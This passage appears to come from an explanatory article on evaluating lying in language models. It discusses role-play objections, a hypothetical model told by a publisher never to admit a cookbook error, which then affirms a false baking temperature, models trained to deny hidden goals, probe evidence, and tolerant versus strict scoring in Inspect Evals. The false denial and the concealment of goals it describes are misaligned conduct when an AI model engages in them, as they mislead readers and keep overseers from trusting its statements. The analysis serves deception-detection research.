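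The importance of the role-play objection depends on who receives the statement. Gemini's speech to an imaginary president misleads nobody. If a company deployed a model as its communications officer and a journalist relied on its false denial, the journalist would hardly care that the model was playing a part. The objection is more serious for researchers who use such transcripts to build a detector for strategic deception, because they may train it to recognise acting instead.

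### One transcript, several verdicts

Suppose a publisher uses the cake model to answer letters from readers and instructs it never to admit an error in the publisher's cookbook. A reader asks whether cakes really bake at 450°F, as the book says. The model replies, "Yes, 450°F is right." The verdict depends on where the evaluator looks for the belief:

| Evidence of belief | What it suggests | Verdict on the reply |
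|---|---|---|
| A neutral direct question | The model believes 450°F | Honest but mistaken |
| The smart-oven program | The model believes 350°F | A lie |
| The probe | The model represents the 450°F claim as false | A lie, if the low score reflects disbelief |
| Related questions whose answers conflict | The model has no settled belief | Not counted as a lie |

The hidden-goal models produce the opposite pattern. Training taught them to deny their goals whenever someone asks, so they give the same denial to a neutral question. Their pursuit of the goals, their training and usually the probe all suggest that the denial is a lie, but an evaluator who always trusted the neutral answer would call them honest. An evaluator who always trusted behaviour would call the cake model a liar, even though it had no evident reason to mislead anyone when it first gave the same answer.

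Evaluators should therefore state which kind of evidence they treated as the model's belief, and publish the exact prompts so readers can see what changed besides the pressure. They should also say whether statements made in a role count, and whether they attribute beliefs to the model as a whole or to the model in one conversation or persona.

Evaluations should be equally open about how they handle unclear answers. Inspect Evals has a tolerant setting, which matches the original test and keeps a belief unless an answer to a related question directly contradicts it, and a strict setting, which discards the belief after a single unclear answer. The same transcript can therefore be scored as a lie under the tolerant setting and as no belief under the strict one. Until a correction in March 2026, the software treated unclear answers to the related questions as contradictions, so older scores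 may not be comparable with newer ones.

Evaluators could also check a sample of their verdicts against a second kind of evidence. For each supposed lie, they could give the model a task that depends on the relevant fact but doesn't mention it, and see whether the result fits the recorded belief. They should do the same for some statements they judged honest, because checking only the supposed lies wouldn't reveal the lies that the test missed.
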